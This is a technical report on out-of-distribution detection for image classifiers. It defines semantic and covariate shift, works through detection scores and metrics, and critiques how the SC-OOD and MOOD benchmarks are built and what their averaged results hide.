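# Semantic and covariate shift in out-of-distribution detection benchmarks: SC-OOD, MOOD and what their averages hide

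## What out-of-distribution detection is, and the two kinds of shift

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of identifying inputs that are unlike a machine-learning model's training data. Most of the research concerns image classifiers. A classifier has a fixed list of classes and assigns one of them to every picture, even when the picture shows nothing on the list. An OOD detector runs alongside the classifier and either accepts the picture as in-distribution (ID), in which case the classifier's answer stands, or flags it for rejection or human review. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the examples of a food classifier whose users upload selfies and a self-driving car, which should hand control back to the driver when it meets an object or scene absent from its training data.

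Classifiers need out-of-distribution detection because they often assign high probabilities to their predictions on inputs unlike their training data. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports that a handwritten-digit classifier, given random noise, assigned its predicted digit an average probability of 91%. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits that work with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection". The 2016 paper's main finding was that these probabilities, though misleading at face value, still tend to be lower on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones, so a detector can use the difference.

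Much of the literature uses CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The classifier learns from 50,000 of them, and the other 10,000 serve as ID test images. A good detector accepts a new photograph of a frog and flags a photograph of a sofa. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images in 100 classes. "ImageNet" usually means ImageNet-1K, a far larger set of photographs in 1,000 classes. It is a subset of ImageNet-21K, whose roughly 21,000 categories come from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy of meaning.

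The sofa is an easy case. A pencil drawing of a frog is harder to agree on, because the classifier has a frog class but none of its training images looked like the drawing.

### Semantic shift and covariate shift

The field has a name for each of these differences. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, define semantic shift through the sets of labels. If $Y_{train}$ is the set of classes in the training data and $Y_{test}$ the set of classes in the test data, semantic shift means that the two sets have no member in common:

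$$Y_{train} \cap Y_{test} = \emptyset$$

Every class in the test data then had probability zero during training. Covariate shift preserves the labels. The test images show training classes only, but the distribution of the images themselves has changed:

$$P_{train}(x) \neq P_{test}(x), \qquad P_{train}(y \mid x) = P_{test}(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the image and $y$ its label. Blurred photographs of frogs, frogs at night and frogs in watercolour all qualify.

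Requiring disjoint label sets is stricter than requiring a change in the label distribution $P(y)$, which is how Yang, Zhou and colleagues write semantic shift. Suppose someone tests a CIFAR-10 classifier on CIFAR-10 photographs, nine in ten of which show dogs. $P(y)$ has changed, but no new class has appeared, so a detector has nothing to flag. Statisticians call this label shift, and disjoint label sets exclude it by definition. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) sets it aside on the ground that it mostly reflects how people curate data, for instance by reweighting classes.

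Covariate shift, the older of the two terms, comes from statistics, where "covariates" are the input variables. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, gives the statistical definition: $P(x)$ changes between training and test while $P(y \mid x)$ does not. People who build OOD benchmarks use the same formula, given above, but mean something narrower. In statistics, covariate shift is a difference between two populations. If the dogs in training were mostly poodles, with some huskies, and the dogs in the test set are mostly huskies, $P(x)$ has shifted. Each test image could still have come from the training set, so a detector that examines one image at a time could not find the shift. In OOD benchmarks, the term describes individual images, such as a sketch or an out-of-focus photo.

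The statistical condition alone also fails to exclude new classes. If $y$ ranges over all possible labels, a picture of a sofa has the same label before and after deployment, so $P(y \mid x)$ stays the same and the arrival of sofas changes only $P(x)$. The added requirement that the images show training classes excludes the sofas. Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues, in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, instead stipulate that $P(y \mid x)$ changes when an unseen class appears. Both conventions sort the frogs and sofas identically.

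A third formulation, from *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), uses features instead of probabilities. An image depends on a semantic feature $s$ and a covariate feature $c$, while its label depends only on $s$. Semantic shift is a change in $s$, and covariate shift is a change in $c$. This is probably the easiest version to think with, and it shows that someone has to decide what belongs in $s$. Beaches and snow are backgrounds in many datasets but labels in ImageNet-21K, so *Rethinking the Evaluation* treats them as semantic and limits covariate features to style, lighting and image alterations such as those used in data augmentation.

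*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) describes the two shifts as orthogonal axes. A driving system that has no class for bicycles meets semantic shift when one appears. The same system sent out at night meets covariate shift, because the categories are familiar but its accuracy is likely to fall. Since the axes are independent, an image can move along either one or along both. For a CIFAR-10 classifier the four combinations look like this:

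| | Looks like the training photographs | Looks different |
|---|---|---|
| Training class | A CIFAR-10 test photograph of a frog: no shift | A pencil drawing of a frog: covariate shift |
| New class | A CIFAR-100 photograph of a bottle: semantic shift | A cropped house number from SVHN: both shifts |

SVHN (Street View House Numbers) is a set of digits cropped from street photographs, all of which belong in the bottom right cell. Other datasets fall into more than one cell. Places365 consists of photographs of scenes, most of which show none of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. When building *OpenOOD*, a shared codebase and set of benchmarks, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) removed 1,305 Places365 images whose content overlapped with those classes. They also removed 1,207 overlapping images, such as pictures of dogs, from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Outside the laboratory, the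 two shifts also tend to occur together. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that one change in where an autonomous system operates can bring both. A delivery robot that moves from a dry city to a snowy one encounters different light and, eventually, objects it has not seen before, such as snowploughs.

Researchers agree on the left-hand column, where the detector should accept the frog and flag the bottle, but they disagree about what it should do with the drawing. The answer may differ between a photo album and a medical scanner.

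The terms near-OOD and far-OOD apply to the bottom row. Near-OOD data is close to the training data, and far-OOD data is obviously unlike it. For Yang, Wang and colleagues, near-OOD datasets have only semantic shift, while far-OOD datasets also have an obvious covariate shift. Their near-OOD datasets for CIFAR-10 are CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, and their far-OOD datasets are Places365, a set of surface textures, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the clothing pictures of FashionMNIST. Mukhoti and colleagues make nearly the same distinction, describing near-OOD data as visually similar to the training data but semantically different, and far-OOD data as different in both respects. They call the top right cell "Shifted".

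In practice, people have used "near-OOD" and "far-OOD" more loosely, to mean hard and easy. Mukhoti and colleagues argue that the terms are not well defined without a measure of nearness that is independent of any model, and the way datasets have been grouped supports them. The OpenOOD benchmark for ImageNet leaves iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, out of its far-OOD group, but Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky identify it as a source of unnecessary covariate shift because its images come from one specialised domain. A near-OOD label is therefore weak evidence that the images differ from the training data only in class.

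### How a detector scores an image

A detector assigns each image $x$ a detection score $S(x)$ and compares it with a threshold $\tau$. It classifies the image as in-distribution (ID) if $S(x) \geq \tau$ and as out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. In this report, a higher score always means more in-distribution, although some papers use the opposite convention.

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline. For each class $k$ the classifier computes a raw number $f_k(x)$, the logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. MSP is the largest of them:

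$$S_{MSP}(x) = \max_k \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_i e^{f_i(x)}}$$

The energy score, from Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, keeps only the denominator of that fraction and takes its logarithm:

$$S_{energy}(x) = \log \sum_i e^{f_i(x)}$$

(This is the negative of the free energy in physics, at a temperature of 1; the sign is flipped so that higher means more ID.) Adding 5 to every logit raises the energy score by 5 but leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Familiar images tend to produce larger logits, so MSP discards useful information. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with one CIFAR-10 image and one SVHN image. MSP gave them 1.0 and 0.99, while the energy score gave them 11.19 and 7.11. This is a single chosen pair, so it shows how the mechanism works but proves little else.

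Two other detectors instead use an image's features, which are the activations in the network's last layer before the logits. The Mahalanobis score, from *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018), measures how far an image's features are from the nearest class average, scaled by how much the training features vary in each direction. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) introduced the k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) score, which uses the distance to the k-th closest training image in feature space, with k = 50 for CIFAR-10. It therefore doesn't need to assume that each class's features follow a bell-shaped distribution.

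ReAct adjusts the network's activations before another score is computed from them. Sun, Guo and Li (2021) observed in *ReAct* that OOD images produce abnormally high activations in a few units, so they cap every activation, typically at the 90th percentile of ID activations, and then compute the energy score as usual. Outlier Exposure, from *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018), is the only one of the six methods that changes how the classifier is trained. It adds outlier images, separate from the OOD test images, and trains the network to spread its probability evenly over the classes for them.

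### Measuring a detector by hand

Every results table reports the same three metrics. In a small example that shows how they work, five ID images score 0.98, 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60, and five OOD images score 0.92, 0.70, 0.55, 0.40 and 0.30.

AUROC stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of ID images accepted against the share of OOD images accepted as the threshold moves. Hendrycks and Gimpel describe it more usefully as the probability that a random ID image scores higher than a random OOD image. Five ID images and five OOD images make 25 pairs. The ID images at 0.98 and 0.95 score higher than all five OOD images. Those at 0.90 and 0.80 score higher than every OOD image except the one at 0.92, and the one at 0.60 scores higher than three. The ID image therefore scores higher in 5 + 5 + 4 + 4 + 3 = 21 of the 25 pairs, which gives an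 AUROC of 0.84. Guessing would give 0.5. Many papers multiply by 100 and print 84.

FPR95 is the share of OOD images that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID images. Lower is better. "FPR" stands for false positive rate; ID counts as positive, so an accepted OOD image is a false positive. With only five ID images, no threshold accepts exactly 95%, so the example uses the nearest workable one, 0.60, which accepts all five. Two of the five OOD images, those scoring 0.92 and 0.70, also pass, so the false positive rate is 40%. Some authors, including Lee and colleagues, instead report the share of OOD images rejected, which here would be 60%.

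FPR95 depends heavily on the worst-scoring ID images, because they set the threshold. Raising the lowest ID score from 0.60 to 0.75 halves FPR95 to 20% but moves AUROC only from 0.84 to 0.88. The two metrics can also rank methods differently. With CIFAR-10 as ID and SVHN as OOD, Liu and colleagues found that energy had the better FPR95 (35.59% against 48.49% for MSP), while MSP had the better AUROC (91.89 against 90.96).

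AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, depends on the mix of ID and OOD test images as well as on the detector. Precision is the share of accepted images that really are ID, and recall is the share of ID images accepted. Going down the toy scores from the top, the precision at each ID image is 1, 1, 3/4, 4/5 and 5/7. The average of these, a standard estimate of the area, is 0.85. If the test set had twice as many OOD images, with each OOD score occurring twice, AUROC would still be 0.84 and the acceptance rate still 40%, but the precisions would become 1, 1, 3/5, 4/6 and 5/9, and AUPR would drop to 0.76.

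Published AUPRs also vary with the share of ID inputs in the test. Hendrycks and Gimpel report three tasks on which MSP reached an AUROC of 95. With ID as the positive class, AUPR was 95 where ID inputs made up half the test, 89 where they made up a third, and 99 where they made up 89%. On that last task, film reviews against product reviews, AUPR fell to 60 when the OOD reviews were the positive class. The tasks differ in other ways too, but an AUPR is nearly impossible to interpret without the ratio of ID to OOD inputs.

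### The usual recipe for a benchmark

Computing any of these metrics requires images that count as OOD. Hendrycks and Gimpel took them from existing datasets, such as the SUN scene photographs, and also used synthetic noise. Drawing on existing datasets became standard practice in the field. Lee and colleagues define the training dataset as in-distribution and the others as OOD. A researcher trains a classifier on, say, CIFAR-10, computes the metric for CIFAR-10 against each of several unrelated datasets, and reports the average.

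Liu and colleagues used six OOD datasets with CIFAR-10: textures, SVHN, Places365, and three versions of other scene collections (LSUN-Crop, LSUN-Resize and iSUN). For the energy score, FPR95 ranged from 8.26% on LSUN-Crop to 52.79% on textures, and the average, which weights every dataset equally, was 33.01%. Researchers choose which datasets to include. Sun, Ming and colleagues tested on five of the six and reported an average of 38.02% for the same score with the same training data; Sun, Guo and Li used all six and got 35.60%. The networks and training runs also differed, so the choice of datasets explains only part of the gap, and the averages don't show how much.

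The recipe is popular because it takes little work and anyone can repeat it. Nobody has to inspect the images, because each one takes its label from the dataset it came in. Researchers in open set recognition, a neighbouring field, instead split a single dataset by class, for example by training on six of the CIFAR-10 classes and testing on the other four. The known and unknown images then share a source, which removes most of the difference in how they look. But as Yang, Wang and colleagues note, this means training the classifier on a non-standard fragment of the dataset, and OOD researchers have preferred to keep their training sets whole.

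When a benchmark labels images as in- or out-of-distribution by their source dataset, the labels also reflect other differences between the datasets, including camera, cropping, resizing and typical colours. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution dataset and SVHN as the out-of-distribution one, and thresholds that accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images, Lee and colleagues raised the share of SVHN images detected from 32.47% with MSP to 96.42% with the full version of their method. SVHN's house numbers differ from CIFAR-10's frogs and trucks in subject, but the two datasets also differ in how their pictures look. The result shows that the detector can tell the datasets apart, but not which of these differences it uses.

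## SC-OOD: sorting test images by what they show

CIFAR-10 has a dog class, and TinyImageNet has six breeds of dog. In the usual setup, CIFAR-10 is ID and TinyImageNet is OOD, so the detector is supposed to accept the CIFAR-10 dogs and flag the TinyImageNet ones. In *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021) argue that this is the wrong goal. The two sets of dogs look much alike, so a detector that separates them perfectly is probably responding to some trace of the source, such as the resizing method. They also argue that a self-driving system would have very limited use if it rejected ordinary vehicles because the pictures came from a new source. They estimate that around 15% of the TinyImageNet test images show one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes.

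SC-OOD, short for semantically coherent OOD detection, is a proposed replacement for the older benchmarks. It counts an image as ID if the image shows a training class, whichever dataset it came from, and as OOD otherwise. In the terms of the previous section, SC-OOD defines the distribution by the labels alone, $p(y)$, while the older benchmarks used images and labels together, $p(x, y)$.

### Building the two benchmarks

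SC-OOD has two versions, one for classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and one for classifiers trained on CIFAR-100. Each draws on six other datasets: Textures, SVHN, TinyImageNet, the scene datasets LSUN and Places365, and the CIFAR dataset not used for training.

Yang and colleagues sorted the images in two steps. First, they compared the class lists and marked every image in a matching class as ID. For the CIFAR-10 cat class, the matches in TinyImageNet were tabby, Persian and Egyptian cats. For dog, they were golden retriever, Labrador, Chihuahua, Yorkshire terrier, German shepherd and standard poodle. TinyImageNet has 10,000 test images in 200 classes, or about 50 per class, so these nine classes supply roughly 450 images. Second, because many photographs contain an object that their class name doesn't suggest, such as a dog in a bucket, the researchers picked these out by eye. The paper does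 not report how many images each step found, how many people did the checking or how often they agreed.

Sorting by class requires labels, so SC-OOD uses the TinyImageNet validation set, although the paper's main text calls it the test set. The resulting counts are as follows.

| Source | Images | Marked ID for CIFAR-10 | Marked ID for CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 5,640 | 0 | 0 |
| SVHN | 26,032 | 0 | 0 |
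| The other CIFAR test set | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet | 10,000 | 1,207 | 2,502 |
| LSUN | 10,000 | 2 | 2,429 |
| Places365 | 36,500 | 1,305 | 2,727 |

All the remaining images are OOD. The 1,207 TinyImageNet images make up 12% of the set, less than the estimated 15%. The count for LSUN jumps from 2 images to 2,429, probably because the CIFAR-100 classes include bed, chair, table and other things that often appear in photos of rooms.

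### Where the matching images went

Yang and colleagues moved the matching images to the ID test set. When they test a CIFAR-10 classifier on TinyImageNet, the ID set contains the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images plus the 1,207 matching TinyImageNet images, and the OOD set contains the other 8,793. Their accuracy figures show that the ID images differ between tests, since the plain classifier labels 95.02% of them correctly in the tests against Textures and SVHN but 92.54% in the test against TinyImageNet.

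Other benchmarks drop these images. Yang and colleagues left them out of OpenOOD a year later, so a TinyImageNet dog is in neither the ID nor the OOD test set there. Descriptions of SC-OOD are not always reliable. *Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring* (2022) correctly describes the images as moving into the ID set, but its example is cats moving from TinyImageNet into CIFAR-100, which has no cat class.

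Dropping the 1,207 matching images, instead of moving them to the in-distribution set, cleans up the labels but doesn't penalise a detector for flagging familiar classes from a new source. Suppose a detector recognises only which dataset an image came from. It gives every CIFAR-10 image a high score and every TinyImageNet image a low one, with the TinyImageNet images in random order. If the benchmark drops the matching images, this detector gets a perfect result, an AUROC of 100 and an FPR95 of 0%, just as it would under the usual recipe.

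If the benchmark moves the 1,207 images to the ID set, the detector must accept all of CIFAR-10 and 647 of the moved images (54%) to accept 95% of the 11,207 ID images. Since it ranks the moved images and the OOD images in random order, it also accepts about the same share of the OOD images, which raises FPR95 from 0% to 54%.

AUROC changes much less, falling only to 94.6, because CIFAR-10 still supplies 89% of the ID images and the detector ranks all of those correctly. The best real detector in the paper reaches 93.90 on TinyImageNet. In the CIFAR-100 version, where the moved images make up 20% of the ID side, the same imaginary detector would get 90.0, while the best real one gets 79.94. A detector can therefore get a good AUROC on SC-OOD without using image content, and FPR95 is a better measure of what the benchmark was designed to test.

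### How far the scores fell

Yang and colleagues ran three published detectors, the energy score, ODIN and MCD, on CIFAR-10 against TinyImageNet, using the networks released with them. ODIN refines MSP by dividing the logits by a constant and slightly altering the image before scoring it. MCD (maximum classifier discrepancy) trains two classifiers to disagree on a set of outlier images and treats disagreement as a sign of OOD data.

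All three detectors were nearly perfect on the old benchmark and poor on the new one. FPR95 rose from 0.46% to 55.0% for ODIN, from 1.56% to 50.6% for energy and from 0.01% to 68.6% for MCD. The paper presents this as evidence that detectors respond to low-level differences between data sources and not to what the images show.

Several things changed between the two benchmarks, however, and the appendix gives the scores after each change. The table shows FPR95 in percent, with AUROC in brackets. UDG is the paper's own method.

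| Detector | Old test set | Validation set instead | Smoother resizing | Images sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 0.46 (99.8) | 14.3 (97.3) | 49.9 (88.3) | 55.0 (88.8) |
| Energy | 1.56 (99.5) | 22.8 (95.9) | 45.6 (90.2) | 50.6 (90.4) |
| MCD | 0.01 (99.9) | 59.1 (93.3) | 61.5 (89.3) | 68.6 (88.9) |
| UDG | 12.3 (97.9) | 18.3 (96.7) | 43.7 (91.0) | 48.3 (91.1) |

For the three older detectors, sorting the images accounts for about a tenth of the rise in FPR95. It changed AUROC by at most half a point, and raised it for ODIN and energy. Nearly all of the drop in performance occurred before any images were reclassified.

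Resizing had the largest effect on ODIN and the energy score. TinyImageNet pictures are larger than CIFAR pictures and have to be shrunk to match. The older benchmark used nearest-neighbour interpolation, which copies each pixel of the small picture from one pixel of the large one and leaves a grainy result. Bilinear interpolation blends neighbouring pixels, which gives a smooth result like the CIFAR images. Switching to it raised FPR95 by 36 points for ODIN and 23 for the energy score, although the pictures still showed the same things.

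MCD's jump from 0.01% to 59.1% came from replacing the test set with the validation set. The paper does not explain it. Two splits of one dataset should have similar content, so the most likely cause is a difference in how the files were prepared. Yang and colleagues also found that MCD overfits the outlier images it trains on, which would make it sensitive to such a difference.

The appendix supports the paper's diagnosis better than the headline comparison does, since changing only the resizing method made two detectors' scores much worse. It doesn't show that detectors did well until a benchmark tested them on content, which is what many people will conclude from the headline comparison.

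### What unlabelled mixed data contributes

Outlier Exposure, which trains the classifier to be unsure about outlier images, assumes that all of them really are outliers. But images collected from the web will include some from the classifier's own classes, such as dogs, and removing them by hand takes a lot of work. Yang and colleagues therefore train on the TinyImageNet training images without labels or cleaning.

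With plain Outlier Exposure, the mixture improved detection, lowering the mean FPR95 over the six datasets from 58.27% to 50.53%. But accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 94.94% to 91.87%, because the network had learned to make less confident predictions for some of the classes it was supposed to recognise.

The paper's own method, unsupervised dual grouping (UDG), tries to find the unlabelled images that belong to the labelled classes. Before each pass through the training data, it divides all the images, labelled and unlabelled, into 1,000 groups with similar features. If labelled images of a single class make up more than 80% of a group, the unlabelled images in that group join the class. The remaining unlabelled images serve as outliers. Regrouping on every pass gives the method a chance to undo mistakes, such as the scorpion that the paper shows in a group of ships. This filtering reduced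 the mean FPR95 to 40.93%. Training the network to predict each image's group as a side task brought it to 36.22%. Accuracy was then 92.94%, still two points below the plain classifier.

The unlabelled data contributes extra examples of the known classes from another source and a cleaner set of outliers. The benefit depends on the setting. In the CIFAR-100 version, UDG had a better mean FPR95 than the energy score, which needs no extra data (75.45% against 81.66%), but almost the same AUROC (79.63 against 79.31), and its accuracy was lower than the plain classifier's (68.51% against 76.65%). On CIFAR-10, replacing the ResNet-18 network with WideResNet-28 cut the energy score's mean FPR95 from 50.03% to 36.96% and narrowed its gap to UDG from 14 points to under 6.

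Finding the known classes among the unlabeled images is also hard. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) checked the choices of a later grouping method, from *Uncertainty-Aware Optimal Transport for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023). Only 14% of the images that method had added to the CIFAR-10 classes belonged there. Peng and colleagues set aside images with middling energy scores, treating them as neither known nor outlier, and reached 80%. They did not run this check on UDG.

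TinyImageNet supplies both the unlabelled training data and one of the six test sets. The images are different, but they come from the same source and classes, so any method that trains on the unlabelled set may have an advantage on that test. This overlap doesn't seem to explain UDG's lead over Outlier Exposure, which trained on the same images. UDG's biggest gain was on Textures, where FPR95 fell from 51.17% to 20.43%, compared with a fall from 58.98% to 50.18% on TinyImageNet.

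### What still looks different

For a CIFAR-10 classifier, sorting substantially changed the labels in only two of the six tests. It moved no images to ID in Textures, SVHN or CIFAR-100, and only two in LSUN. Apart from those two, the ID images in these four tests all come from CIFAR-10 and the OOD images all come from other datasets, as in the usual setup.

This hardly matters for CIFAR-100, because its photographs resemble those in CIFAR-10. The house numbers in SVHN and the close-up surfaces in Textures differ from CIFAR-10 in both subject and look. UDG's FPR95 was 13.26% on SVHN and 20.43% on Textures, against 42% to 50% on the other four datasets. Together, SVHN and Textures account for a third of the weight in the mean.

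Yang and colleagues describe the covariate shift in the moved images as negligible, but their own accuracy figures cast doubt on this. In the TinyImageNet test, the classifier averaged 92.54% over 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and 1,207 moved images. It scored 95.02% on the CIFAR-10 images alone, which implies an accuracy of 72% on the moved ones. The same calculation gives 85% for the images moved from Places365. For CIFAR-100, it gives 41% on the moved TinyImageNet images, compared with 76.65% on CIFAR-100's own images.

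These images are harder for the classifier, perhaps because their appearance differs more than a person would notice, or because the object is small and shares the frame with others, like the dog in its bucket. Either way, the benchmark labels them ID, so the detector is supposed to give them high detection scores. With CIFAR-100, the classifier gets more than half of the TinyImageNet images that the detector should accept wrong. Someone who uses a detector to catch unreliable predictions might well prefer it to flag those images.

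SC-OOD is little help with the pencil drawing of a frog, because its designers limited it to real photographs whose covariate shift they thought small enough to ignore. Later full-spectrum benchmarks cover drawings and heavy blur.

### Deciding whether an image shows a training class

Whether an image shows a training class is clear for a photograph of one dog but less clear for a bedroom. Recalcati, Garcea and colleagues (2023), in *Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, point out that one picture can be correctly labelled "bed" in ImageNet and "bedroom" in Places365. CIFAR-100 has a bed class, so sorting the bedroom images in LSUN and Places365 requires deciding how large or central the bed must be. Images of people pose the same problem. *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?* (2023) excludes images that probably contain humans when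 CIFAR-100 is the ID dataset, because CIFAR-100 has classes for men, women and children.

The SC-OOD counts suggest that the sorting missed some of these objects. For CIFAR-100, it marked 24% of LSUN as ID but only 7% of Places365, though both are collections of scenes. The true rates may well differ, because LSUN has ten kinds of scene and Places365 has 365, many of them outdoors. Still, the sorting involved looking for chairs and passers-by in 36,500 small images, and no error rate has been published. Images with missed objects count as OOD, so a detector that correctly accepts them as ID gets a lower score.

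For CIFAR-100, Yang and colleagues report in OpenOOD that they removed 1,305 images from Places365, the same number as for CIFAR-10, but SC-OOD counts 2,727 Places365 images as ID for CIFAR-100. If the printed figure is right, at least 1,422 of those images remain in OpenOOD's OOD set.

*A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) uses a rule instead of judgement by eye. It places the CIFAR-100 classes in WordNet and removes any TinyImageNet class that matches one of them or lies below one in the hierarchy. This removes 42 of the 200 classes, or 21%, which is close to the 25% of images that SC-OOD marks as ID. Anyone can repeat the procedure, but it works on class names, so it would miss the dog in the bucket. It also requires some judgement, because CIFAR-100 classes have no WordNet identifiers and the researchers had to assign them by hand.

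Recalcati and colleagues grade overlap on a scale instead of giving a yes-or-no answer. Working with a scene classifier, they grade each class in another scene dataset, SUN397, from 0 (the same as an ID class) through 1 (related in meaning) and 2 (usually contains features typical of an ID class) to 3 (none of these). Counting grade 2 as ID instead of OOD reduces the number of OOD classes in SUN397 from 78 to 46. The method of judging overlap may also affect which detector scores best. OODL, which fits a separate outlier detector to the network's features, had the best AUROC of six methods when Recalcati and colleagues sorted ImageNet classes by WordNet distance, and the worst on the hand-labelled versions. Those versions also contain images from an additional source, so the labels are not the only difference. But they suspect that some of their manual labels matched the classifier's tendencies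 and rewarded its mistakes.

The claim that CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 share no classes also needs qualification, because some of their classes are closely related. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) keeps only 50 of the CIFAR-100 classes as OOD data for a CIFAR-10 classifier because it considers others, such as bear and fox, too close to dog and cat. SC-OOD keeps all 100. A fox is not a dog, so by SC-OOD's definition the detector should flag it. The stricter filter therefore removes mainly hard cases rather than wrong labels.

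### Who uses it now

Researchers who train on unlabelled mixtures still use SC-OOD in its original form. Peng and colleagues tested on both versions in December 2025, with the same six datasets and TinyImageNet again as the unlabelled set, and brought the mean FPR95 for CIFAR-10 down to 13.06%. The sorting also continues in OpenOOD, which removes the TinyImageNet and Places365 images that overlap with CIFAR. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) does the same, so its CIFAR results do not test whether a detector accepts a dog from another dataset.

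## The MOOD suite: ten datasets ordered by image complexity

The MOOD suite takes its name from the detector it was collected to test, which is short for multi-level out-of-distribution detection. *MOOD* (Lin, Dutta Roy and Li, 2021) introduced the detector, which was designed to use less computation on easy images. Testing it required OOD data of varying complexity, so they collected ten datasets ranging from very simple pictures to busy ones. Other researchers now use these datasets as a benchmark.

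Lin and colleagues were interested in how much detail each image contains, so they followed the usual practice of counting every image from another dataset as OOD. SC-OOD instead classifies images by what they show.

### A detector that can stop early

Most detectors run an image through the whole network before scoring it. Lin and colleagues reasoned that an early layer can already distinguish a grey handwritten digit from a colour photograph of an animal. Their network has five blocks of layers with a classifier after each block, and processing can stop at any of these exits. Stopping at the first exit takes about a quarter of the full network's computation.

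The size of the image file decides which exit an image takes. PNG compression shrinks flat areas a great deal and fine detail or noise very little, and it loses no information, so the compressed size is a rough measure of complexity. If $L(x)$ is the compressed size of image $x$ and $L_{max}$ is the largest size among the ID images, the exit number is

$$I(x) = \min\left(\left\lceil 5 \cdot \frac{L(x)}{L_{max}} \right\rceil,\ 5\right)$$

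If the largest ID file were 3,000 bytes, an average MNIST digit, at 456 bytes, would leave at exit 1, and an average CIFAR-10 photograph, at 2,271 bytes, at exit 4. This rule doesn't depend on the network, which has never seen any OOD images. Lin and colleagues also tried using the network's scores instead, flagging an image at the first exit where its score fell below the threshold. With CIFAR-100 as ID, that raised the mean FPR95 from 57.09% to 66.35%.

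At each exit the detector uses the energy score. Typical energy scores differ from exit to exit, so a single threshold would be too strict at some exits and too lenient at others. The adjusted energy score corrects for this by subtracting the average ID score at the same exit:

$$S_{adj}(x) = S_i(x) - \bar{S}_i$$

Here $S_i(x)$ is the energy score at exit $i$ and $\bar{S}_i$ is its average over ID images. The adjustment raised the mean AUROC slightly, from 90.70 to 91.29 with CIFAR-10 as ID and from 84.33 to 85.07 with CIFAR-100.

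The detector saved up to 71% of the computation on simple data, and 22% on average over the ten datasets, compared with always using the last exit. The average saving would have been smaller if the suite had included fewer very simple datasets.

### The ten datasets

Lin and colleagues list the datasets in order of their average PNG size. The two CIFAR datasets are included for comparison.

| Dataset | What it shows | Images | Mean PNG size (bytes) | Preparation |
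|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 10,000 | 456 | Padded to 32 × 32, extended to three colour channels |
| K-MNIST | Handwritten Japanese characters | 10,000 | 799 | As MNIST |
| Fashion-MNIST | Clothing | 10,000 | 917 | As MNIST |
| LSUN-crop | Small pieces of scene photographs | 10,000 | 1,498 | Random 32 × 32 crops |
| SVHN | House numbers | 26,032 | 1,736 | Shorter side resized to 32, centre cropped |
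| Textures | Close-up surfaces | 5,640 | 2,165 | As SVHN |
| STL10 | Animals and vehicles | 8,000 | 2,222 | As SVHN |
| *CIFAR-100* | *Objects, animals, people* | *10,000* | *2,247* | *Already 32 × 32* |
| Places365 | Scenes | 328,500 | 2,255 | As SVHN |
| *CIFAR-10* | *Animals and vehicles* | *10,000* | *2,271* | *Already 32 × 32* |
| iSUN | Scenes | 8,925 | 2,690 | As SVHN |
| LSUN-resize | Whole scene photographs | 10,000 | 2,695 | Shrunk to 32 × 32 |

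The SVHN row gives the size of the full test set, as in SC-OOD. Lin and colleagues state that they used entire test sets, but their own table lists 10,000 images for SVHN.

An image's PNG size depends on how it was cropped or resized as well as on what it shows. LSUN-crop and LSUN-resize come from the same collection of scene photographs, yet LSUN-crop is fourth in the order and LSUN-resize is last. A small crop from a large photograph may contain only a piece of wall, which compresses well, while shrinking the photograph fits the whole room into the same number of pixels. Subject also doesn't explain the differences among the three most complex datasets. Places365, iSUN and LSUN-resize all show scenes, but the iSUN and LSUN-resize files are about 19% larger than the Places365 files.

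The suite is varied, but seven of its ten datasets are of just two kinds: three contain grey images in the MNIST format and four contain scene photographs. For a CIFAR classifier, most of the ten show new subjects and also look obviously different from the training images, so they belong in the cell for both semantic and covariate shift.

Choi, Chung and Jeong (2023), in *Optimizing Three Critical Factors for Practical and Effective OOD Detection Fine-tuning*, use a version with eleven datasets, which they call the MOOD benchmark and describe as more diverse than SC-OOD. The added dataset is whichever CIFAR dataset the classifier was not trained on, so a CIFAR-10 classifier is also tested on CIFAR-100. This adds a test with new classes but almost no change in how the images look.

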